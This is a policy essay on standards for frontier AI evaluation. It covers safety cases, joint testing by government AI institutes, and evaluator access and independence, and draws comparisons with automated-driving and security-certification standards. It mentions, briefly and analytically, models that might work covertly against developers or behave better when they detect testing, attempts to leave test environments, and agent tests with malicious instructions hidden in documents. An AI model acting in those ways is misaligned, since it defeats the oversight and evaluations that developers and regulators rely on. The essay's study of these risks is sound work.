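For models that reach its automated-research threshold, Anthropic wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Achieving this would be impressive, and others could check it. But it would not show how many weaknesses both groups had missed, and Anthropic makes no guarantee that its protections will hold against attackers who keep adapting.

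Both companies are now moving towards written arguments for safety, which other industries call safety cases, instead of fixed lists of safeguards. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

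A process standard could specify what such an argument must contain. OpenAI's safeguards reports already cover the ways harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works, the remaining risk and the limitations of the evidence. Most developers could probably adopt that outline without changing much else, and reviewers could then compare companies' arguments.

The standard still couldn't specify how good the argument has to be. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and would like third parties to determine which arguments are adequate. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do this until governments do. Those third parties have little basis for these judgements yet. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo Research examine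 whether its models could work covertly against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

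## Who can run the tests, and whether others get the same result

Third parties can judge a developer's evidence only if the tests give similar results when others run them. Before a committee standardises a way to test concrete, several laboratories usually test the same batch and compare their figures. If the figures are close, the written method is evidently clear enough for others to follow. A network of government institutes has held three exercises somewhat like this for AI. Its ten members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

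| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, exam questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each |
| July 2025, data leaks and fraud | Two unnamed models working as agents | Errands with simulated tools, in nine languages | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
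| July 2025, cyber | Two unnamed open models | 119 capture-the-flag tasks | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |

The United States took no part in the July 2025 round. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for a later published round and found none.

### Six points apart on school maths

Only the first exercise directly compared scores from different institutes. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives results for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The institutes chose these tests to practise testing together, knowing that both were probably too easy to tell good models apart. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation of the three scores.

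| Test | US | UK | Singapore | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first attempt | 96.4 | 94.8 | 89.9 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.4 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.7 |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's score was 6.5 points lower. The teams had documented their settings, but they had to share code and logs and read transcripts together to find the cause. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and cut off its output at different lengths. A model that is cut off before it gives its answer gets no marks, even if the answer would have been right.

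None of the teams made a mistake on SQuAD2.0. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team had it reason before answering and spent extra time improving detailed instructions. How much of this extra work, called elicitation, is appropriate depends on what the tester wants to know.

If scores vary between laboratories along a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, two laboratories' scores will differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or about 2.8*s*, in 95% of cases. Three institutes are far too few to estimate *s* well, but the SQuAD2.0 figures suggest that two competent teams could easily differ by 13 points. For GSM8K, debugging reduced this range from about 9 points to between 2 and 3. The British and American teams reported margins of error of no more than 0.6 points, but these reflect only how precisely each team measured with its own set-up.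 A regulator comparing two companies needs to know how close another team's result would be.

### Disagreement among the markers

In the second exercise, Singapore's institute ran nearly all the tests, so the relevant comparison was between markers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how a third model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people from the institutes then marked it too. The model and the people disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the marking model had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful content.

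The human marks used as a reference can also vary. Annotators occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The Canadian team found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright abuse under Canadian law, because Eliot's copyright there expired at the start of 2016. EU law protects works for 70 years after the author's death, so an answer that passes in Canada could fail in the EU.

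Marking was harder still in the third exercise, where the models acted as agents. They had to move money, send files or post messages, sometimes for a malicious user and sometimes with a malicious instruction hidden in a document. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one marking model disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. The weaker of the two agents behaved safely on about 23% of tasks. A marking model that wrongly passed a quarter of all tasks would raise that pass rate to 48%.

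Even if every institute in the network had got the same scores, they could have misinterpreted them. On tasks with sensitive information, the weaker agent scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team examined such results and concluded that the agents were often just worse at operating the tools they needed to do harm. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

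### Changing one setting at a time

In the July 2025 cyber tests, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia first checked that their set-ups matched, then varied particular settings to compare those settings rather than the institutes. They used 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from InterCode.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. The better model succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on InterCode and a tenth on Cybench. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the better model's InterCode score by 39% but hardly affected the other model, possibly because that model had other settings that limited its randomness. (The exercise's list of key findings swaps the two models.) Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no statistically significant effect on success, but without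 the Python tool, one model used roughly 13 times as many tokens on InterCode and the other roughly 120 times as many.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped, and most of the benefit came before the first million. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models. They were proved right nine months later, when Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on AISI's practice network. They advised evaluators to try several limits first, then set the final one beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping. That advice would have stayed useful longer than any fixed limit, but evaluators who follow it can't know in advance how much the tests will cost.

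### Harnesses and broken tasks

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models, which is sensible because a company can't raise it by building a better harness. A risk assessor might well prefer the higher figure, since an attacker would use whatever harness works best. A standard that required "the ARC-AGI-3 score" without naming the harness would let a company choose either figure.

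Some tests are faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix real software bugs, and automatic checks decide whether each fix works. OpenAI helped create the set in 2024 by having programmers screen out bad problems. In February 2026 it published an audit of the 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had checks that rejected correct fixes. Such checks lower scores, but the audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises them. OpenAI also found flawed tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

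The July 2025 exercise had the same problem on a smaller scale. The instructions for one InterCode task were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed because of this error. A search of the transcripts found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A better agent could have worked around many of these faults, so the failures reflect both the agents and the test. In a loss-of-control assessment, the result also depends on how evaluators score cheating, as METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

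### What a reporting standard could repair

A standard could require evaluators to report the model version, harness, instructions, temperature, token limit, number of attempts and scoring software. Reporting these would take little effort. Anyone reading Astra's two scores would know why they differed, and the AI Office could ask a company why it had chosen the harness with the lower score.

Reporting how tests are run would not have fixed SWE-bench Verified. The tasks and the instructions for running them were already public, but the checks were faulty, and someone had to go through the problems individually to find that out. Reporting also would not have settled which instructions the three institutes should use on SQuAD2.0. It lets others see what the testers chose, but someone still has to judge whether they chose well.

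*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice guide from the network (now called NAAIMES), advises evaluators to always score answers the same way for every model. Whether the models should also get the same instructions depends on the purpose of the test. Identical instructions are right for finding out which model responds better to a given prompt, but they can understate what a model is able to do. The guide also tells evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, and to record every change they make while improving their instructions.

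The guide came out about twenty months after the first exercise and covers only automatically graded questions, both multiple-choice and open-ended. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, judgements by specialists, a model's tendency to misbehave and human uplift, which together account for most of the evidence on the four risks in the Code. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will pay particular attention to agents next. Starting with the easy cases was reasonable, and the guide's scope gives a fair idea of how much ten institutes could agree on by the summer of 2026.

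Tests of dangerous capabilities are also harder to report. In an article for the network, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about aims and methods, but use "selective disclosure" to withhold weapons and cyber datasets and insights into how to get around safeguards. But the three institutes solved their GSM8K problem by reading one another's logs. A published summary of the settings would therefore not be enough for a weapons test, and at least one other evaluator would need permission to see everything.

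### Where the expertise is

Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes in the network ran the models and built the analysis tools in every exercise. In July 2025 Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. There is no record that Kenya may rerun the tests it helped write, or that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three exercises. Lack of money can't fully explain their smaller role, since Canada is rich, and the documents don't show whether either institute wanted a larger one.

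The marking models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that, under this division of labour, the institutes best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring. No Indian institute belongs to the network.

Few organisations have tested the most capable models before release: the developers, a handful of government institutes (chiefly AISI and CAISI), and a few independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular.

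Access to models is probably the main reason. The network mostly tested models that anyone can download, but most of the leading models are closed, and an outsider can test one before release only with the developer's agreement. The developer also decides whether evaluators can examine the model's inner workings or only send it questions. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders who probe a model for faults risk losing access or facing legal threats.

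Computing costs keep out many others. The July 2025 cyber tests allowed 2.5 million tokens for each of 10 attempts at 119 tasks, or up to 3 billion tokens per model for a single combination of settings. A reliable comparison on AISI's practice network would require 42 attempts per model, which could take 4.2 billion tokens. An evaluator who can't afford this may have to run fewer attempts and accept a wider margin of error. NAAIMES leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

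Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon can also require classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear device would work, the person grading it may need information that governments keep secret, and a private laboratory can't obtain that information by following a standard. Government institutes therefore have an advantage that more funding for independent evaluators would not remove.

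Qualified staff are also scarce. A good evaluator of biological risk has to understand both laboratory work and language models, and most people who have learned to do this work did so at organisations that already had access. Marking can be a bottleneck too. In the second exercise, most languages had only a few people to check the answers.

### Letting outsiders in

The Code tries to widen the circle by requiring independent external evaluators. In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have "adequately qualified" outsiders evaluate its model for systemic risks and must give them suitable access, information and time. It is excused in two cases:

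- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a reference model that has already gone through a full assessment.
- The company looked for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is reasonable, because the AI Office can't fairly punish a company for a shortage it didn't create. But it makes the rule weakest for the risks with the fewest evaluators. A company may set demanding qualification criteria and find that nobody meets them, and the Code gives the AI Office little basis for calling those criteria excessive. An agreed standard for evaluators would help more here than another standard for tests.

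Two developers have since committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies could solve much of the access problem. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident learned things at OpenAI's offices that no outside test would have revealed. But embedding doesn't make evaluators independent. If the company chooses them, controls what they see and can remove them, they have a reason to soften their criticism. Adan and colleagues count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer. They also expect independent evaluators to be able to repeat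 their tests and continue evaluating over time. By that definition, a pledge that a company can withdraw provides less independence than a legal duty to admit evaluators.

Illinois and California have passed laws adopting audit duties or registers of auditors. An audit duty creates demand for audits, and a register lists the auditors companies may hire, but neither can ensure that two auditors would reach the same conclusion about the same model. Security certification deals with this problem partly by accrediting laboratories, but an accrediting body needs a method to check them against.

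### Who should write the standard

Many of the people who understand these tests work for the companies the standard would regulate, or for evaluators that depend on those companies for access. If they write the standard, they will probably base it on what they already do, even with good motives, because people tend to trust the tools they have used. A laboratory with a different test harness would then have to switch or go without the presumption of conformity, and better methods from outside the group might never be considered.

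Adan and colleagues see this happening already in AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for third-party evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025. They argue that organisations which already had the necessary infrastructure did most of the drafting of such standards. They checked eight evaluations with African evaluators against AEF-1, and none documented all of its conditions. They concede that few academic evaluations anywhere would, which weakens this evidence. High requirements may also be justified, because an evaluator without enough time or computing power can miss a dangerous capability, and lowering the requirements would not help the public.

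A committee without the testers would be worse off, at least for test methods. Nearly every fault in this section was found only when someone ran the test or read the transcripts. Capable generalists might well have chosen SWE-bench Verified, which was famous, automatic and checked by programmers. They might also have specified eight worked examples for GSM8K and assumed that was enough. The Ombudsman's inquiry showed that JTC 21 doesn't publish its experts' affiliations, so the public can't easily tell how many of them have run such tests.

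The testers don't need the final say, however. They know how a score changes with the harness, but they have no special authority on how much risk Europeans should accept, or on whether an answer is harmful in Polish. A committee could ask them for data and let a wider group decide what conclusions the data support. It could also require that a laboratory that didn't help design a test has reproduced the result. This would make it harder for a few organisations to write their habits into law, and it would show whether the written method is complete.

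Proposals to involve the institutes in standards predate the network's first meeting. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that members should work towards consensus on some safety practices, starting with companies' safety frameworks. UK AISI now says that progress will require coordination between institutes, standards bodies and jurisdictions.

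The AI Office is the obvious contributor in Europe. It was one of the three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and it has seen how settings affect a score. Companies' reports under the Code will give it more evidence than any committee has. But the Office also enforces the Act, so if it drafted a test method, a company that failed the test would be disputing the result with the body that wrote the method. The Office could instead pay for comparisons between laboratories and give the results to JTC 21.

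Such comparisons can be small. After the third exercise, Singapore and Korea jointly tested whether agents leak data during routine work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* presents the test as a source of lessons about joint testing as well as about agents. For Article 55, the useful comparison would have several laboratories separately run the same cyber test on the same closed frontier model, with the developer's permission and without seeing one another's scores, but none of the network's three published exercises did this.

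## Automated driving: standards written while the science moved

Car engineers have also had to write standards without tests that everyone trusts. Many cars use machine learning to recognise pedestrians, lanes and other vehicles, and nobody can prove that the software will recognise all of them. Still, the industry has published standards for such systems since 2019, and the United Nations has drawn up rules for self-driving cars.

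### A car that works as designed and still crashes

The older standard, ISO 26262 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as one caused by a loose wire to the brake controller. Engineers who follow it look for possible faults in advance, judge how badly each could hurt someone, and add a back-up or a warning.

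The camera, computer and brakes can all work while the software mistakes a pedestrian in a dark coat for a shadow. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this error, because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explains that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". That assumption works for a brake pedal, because an engineer can specify completely what it should do. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers train software on examples instead.

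In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver wasn't watching the road.

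### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO began work on this problem in 2016. In January 2019 it published ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, as a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that needs less agreement than a full standard. Its 54 pages were meant mainly for driver assistance, where a person still has to watch the road, and ISO warned that higher levels of automation might need additional measures. In June 2022 ISO replaced it with the full standard, ISO 21448, which has 181 pages, covers every level of automation and adds a chapter on monitoring cars after sale.

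Engineers who use ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios into four groups. The sheet of ice example comes from a German study of the standard, and the other examples are invented.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A parked lorry that the camera reliably recognises | Low sun that blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | Odd roadworks that nobody tested but the car handles | A sheet of ice sliding off a lorry, if nobody thought of it |

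For a known hazard, the manufacturer can change the design or restrict where the car may drive itself. To find unknown hazards, it looks for new scenarios, for instance by randomly varying simulations. It must then use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*).

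ISO 21448 doesn't specify how low the remaining risk must be. One of its example limits, derived from traffic statistics, is "one accident per X km", where X is a placeholder like the Code's "X-Y%". It defines unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts" (ISO, 2022). According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no figures for the acceptable number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

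Even with an agreed figure, proving that a car meets it takes a lot of driving. Suppose X is 10 million and accidents happen independently at a constant rate. A car exactly at the limit has a probability of e^(−*d*/X) of driving *d* kilometres without an accident, which falls to 5% when *d* is about three times X. The manufacturer would need 30 million accident-free kilometres to show with 95% confidence that the car meets the limit. A hundred test cars, each covering 500 km a day, would take about 20 months to drive that far. A model twice as safe as the limit would still fail the test 78% of the time, because it would have at least one accident over that distance. If the manufacturer updated the software in the meantime, it would also have to argue that the earlier kilometres still counted.

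The definitions have problems too. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the standard uses "hazardous behaviour" to define hazards and several other terms, but never defines the phrase itself. They conclude that even the standard's central aim lacks a clear definition. They propose a one-sentence fix, which the standard still lacked after three years of experience with the provisional document.

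Putze and colleagues report that German rules on autonomous vehicles treat compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. The standard thus gained an effect rather like a presumption of conformity within a year of its publication, which makes the undefined term more serious than it might be in a voluntary guide. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

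### A safety argument instead of a pass mark

In the United States, Underwriters Laboratories and the company Edge Case Research took another approach with UL 4600, which they had produced by 2020. The standard requires a manufacturer to write a safety case, the kind of argument that Anthropic and OpenAI are now moving towards. For a shuttle bus, the main claim might be that the bus is safe on one route in daylight. A supporting claim would be that it detects pedestrians well enough, with test results as evidence.

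*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that an early version of UL 4600 required the evidence on perception to include at least how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. That version didn't prescribe a test. The manufacturer also decides what "safe" means, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains. One company could therefore accept a miss rate that another would consider unsafe.

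*Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) objected that UL 4600 provided no benchmarks for road tests and no criteria for safety or performance. Defenders of UL 4600 can reply that a slow campus shuttle and a motorway lorry need different evidence, so a single benchmark would suit neither. The standard also contains long lists of unusual conditions for manufacturers to consider, which makes it harder to leave one out unnoticed. These are good reasons to use UL 4600 to organise evidence, but weaker reasons to give a company legal protection for following it, because a reviewer still has to decide whether the company's safety argument is good enough.

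### Provisional documents for AI

In 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, again as a publicly available specification. It adapts the development steps of ISO 26262 to AI. Engineers give the AI system its own safety requirements and check that it meets them, paying more attention to training data than ordinary software needs.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into a target for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that no one has done this for "level 3" cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. A developer could follow ISO/PAS 8800 and reach a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 without knowing whether that was low enough.

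ISO/TS 5083, which succeeded the technical report ISO/TR 4804, covers the design and testing of the whole automated driving system. It is a "technical specification", another kind of document that ISO uses before a field is ready for a full standard. ISO published provisionally because manufacturers were already selling cars with automated functions and needed common terms and procedures, but the committees couldn't yet agree on methods for the more advanced functions. In 2019, for example, they could describe good practice for emergency braking but not for a car without a driver.

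ISO/PAS 8800 soon needed additions as well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), which considers cars that contain large language models, finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a system pursues what people want. It concludes that the solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such cars.

### From traffic jams to all driving

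UN Regulation No. 157 shows how rules can be more precise when they cover less. It applies to automated lane keeping, which drives a car along its lane while the person behind the wheel does something else. The first version, from 2020, allowed this only up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists with a barrier between the two directions, which in practice mostly meant motorway traffic jams.

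Within those limits the drafters could write a formula. When a slower vehicle cuts in, visibly and at a steady speed, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows for a short delay and then braking at 6 m/s². If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the car must cope with anything over about 1.2 seconds. A technician with a test track can check that, and two technicians should agree.

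Amendments in 2022 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes. Even this narrow regulation relies on more than track tests, because its assessors must also be competent in ISO 21448.

The UN's general rules rely much less on fixed limits. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving, one for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and one that also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The work took roughly ten years, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible tests on roads, tracks and simulators, and monitoring after sale. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these requirements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to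 minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

The rules do contain a threshold, but it is qualitative. A system must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Authorities will need to interpret this, and the official guidance was still a draft when the forum voted. A month before the vote, experts were still discussing whether "other road user" should include animals, and some asked whether a car would then have to react to insects. China plans more detailed national rules on top of the common text.

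The regulation for countries with prior approval is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified those countries that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected start date about a month after the vote, which can't be right for this regulation. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives a start date of January 2027.

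### Whether the standards made cars safer

Nobody has shown how many crashes these standards prevented. Researchers would need to compare similar manufacturers that did and didn't follow them, but manufacturers that follow a voluntary standard are probably more careful anyway. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis. It is good evidence about the company's cars, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any standard.

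The best-known automated driving failure since ISO 21448 was published happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually the safe response to a crash, and the taxi did it as planned, but here it caused further harm. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

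The crash illustrates the critics' point that a company can search diligently for unknown hazards and still miss one. It doesn't prove that a process standard is useless, since US law didn't require Cruise to follow one. The best reply to the critics is that ISO 21448 requires the search to continue after release. Manufacturers must set up monitoring and reconsider the risk when they discover a new hazard. The standard therefore works better if regulators also receive crash reports, as they do in the United States, and can take cars off the road.

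After the June vote, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, described the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). That view is harder to reconcile with a presumption of conformity, which attaches to the current text.

### What frontier AI can and can't borrow

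A committee could follow ISO, which published a limited document in 2019 and replaced it three and a half years later. It could also start with one narrow problem, as the UN did with driving in traffic jams. Containment during tests is a good candidate. Safety cases can also be used for frontier AI, provided that an independent reviewer has the skill and authority to reject a bad one.

The UN could start with rules for automated driving in traffic jams because a car can be limited to an operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive itself. A manufacturer can program the car to hand over control when it leaves the motorway. A developer can restrict who uses a frontier model and for what, but the same model can be used to fix a hospital's software or to look for ways to break into it, and no similarly clear boundary separates the two uses.

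Car standards also mostly leave out people who want to cause harm. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep, but excludes cyber attacks and deliberate abuse. Biological attacks, hacking and manipulation usually involve someone looking for the scenario that the developer missed, whereas road hazards such as ice occur regardless of a vehicle's weaknesses. Loss of control is closer to the hazards that car standards cover, because it needs no attacker, but an AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which a car does not do.

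The biggest difference between automated driving and frontier AI is in the data. Crashes are common enough to count, and insurers, police and hospitals have recorded them for decades, so a regulator can compare a driverless taxi with an ordinary driver. No similar record exists of attacks that models made possible, and a society can't wait for enough catastrophes to estimate how often they happen. The closest substitute would be the rate of lesser failures, such as a model's attempts to leave its test environment per million runs. Anthropic's review of its own test runs was a start, but developers would need to agree on what counts as a run and an attempt before anyone could compare their figures. They would also need evidence that fewer small failures mean a lower risk of a large one.

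## Security certification: from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

Computer security standards exist because of attackers, whom car standards mostly leave out. Nobody can conclusively establish that a product will withstand attack, because tests cover only the attacks somebody has thought of, and attackers keep finding new ones. Governments have still certified products as secure since 1984, first against a fixed set of classes and later under a general framework with separate requirements for each type of product.

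### The Orange Book

By about 1970 the US military wanted computers that people with different security clearances could use at the same time. In August 1983 the Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which sorted products into seven classes. The counts below come from *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a history by someone who reviewed the Orange Book before publication. They include repeat evaluations of new versions.

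| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing, the class for all other products | – |
| C1 | Users control who can read their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A more rigorous design based on a formal security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse fully | 5 |
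| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

The Orange Book's developers expected vendors to start at C2 and work their way up, but few customers wanted the higher classes. From B1 upwards, the system had to stop secret information from reaching people without clearance, even if a user wanted to share it. Businesses had no use for this, and a navy experiment found that a system built this way was almost unusable for military email. Schaefer adds in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. The drafters had agreed on a definition of security, but it suited fewer and fewer of the computers people were buying.

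Evaluators and vendors also disagreed about what the text meant. Drafts had named real systems as examples of each class, but the final version did not. An online forum on how to interpret the criteria collected more than 2,500 entries. One from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", which is about as vague as "appropriate" in the Code. Evaluators also began to insist on design documents that the book didn't require for the lower classes. Vendors hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, but their own developers didn't use them.

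Each Orange Book class combined a set of security features with a level of scrutiny. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a 2013 blog post, calls these preset packages a strength and a problem. A company with a simple product couldn't get the most thorough examination unless it added the features of the highest class.

In 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published their own criteria, ITSEC. Under ITSEC, the vendor stated what its product did, and a separate level indicated how thoroughly evaluators had checked it. Vendors that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. The Common Criteria, which combined the American, European and Canadian criteria, replaced both systems from 1999. It is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408.

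### How a router gets its certificate

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a router to the US military. Since July 2002, US policy has required evaluated products for systems that handle national security information. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, and Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a review by a former evaluator of network products, describe the steps:

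1. Experts write a protection profile, a set of security requirements for one type of product. A profile for network devices might require a router to keep a log and encrypt administrators' connections.
2. The manufacturer writes a security target. This states the exact version, which parts of the product the evaluation covers and what they do. Say it claims that the router supports twelve encryption methods.
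3. Under the original system, the security target also names an assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means more design documents and more thorough testing, not more security features.
4. The manufacturer chooses an accredited laboratory and negotiates the price. Evaluators set up the router from the manufacturer's own instructions and offer it the encryption methods one at a time. If only nine work, the manufacturer has to correct the router or the claim. The evaluators also search public sources for known flaws and try to exploit them.
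5. A national body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. In the United States this is the National Information Assurance Partnership, managed by the National Security Agency. The security target and a summary become public, but the full report doesn't.
6. Other countries accept the certificate, so the manufacturer needn't repeat the evaluation. In 2006 this applied to levels 1 to 4. By March 2021 the arrangement had 31 members, 17 of which issued certificates while the others only accepted them, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022).

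The certificate states only that one version of the router, in one configuration, met the requirements in its security target. The US committee that sets the purchasing policy warns that being on the list of certified products doesn't by itself make a product secure.

Evaluators limit the search for flaws by specifying an attacker. In evaluations based on a protection profile, the attacker usually has "basic attack potential", meaning limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Patel points out, however, that products which need certificates tend to attract stronger attackers.

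### What went wrong

By the time a product was certified, the manufacturer had often released a newer version. When GAO surveyed US agencies, 10 of the 18 that had bought certified products complained that the products on the certified list weren't the current versions. Laboratory officials said that manufacturers took about six months to prepare the documents before testing could start. The evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. With every later security patch, the owner of a certified router must either install it and stop running the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known vulnerability.

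Some certificates applied only to conditions that customers were unlikely to meet. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a critique of the level 4 certificate for a version of Windows, whose evaluation assumed well-managed users with no hostile intentions. The paper also identifies a certificate for a network camera that assumed attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to its local network. Evaluators therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection, which many attackers would try first. If evaluators found a flaw, the manufacturer could remove the affected feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it.

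To earn an assurance level in early Common Criteria evaluations, vendors still had to produce extensive design documents, as they had for Orange Book evaluations. But according to Lipner, vulnerability researchers showed from the late 1990s onward that evaluated commercial products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones.

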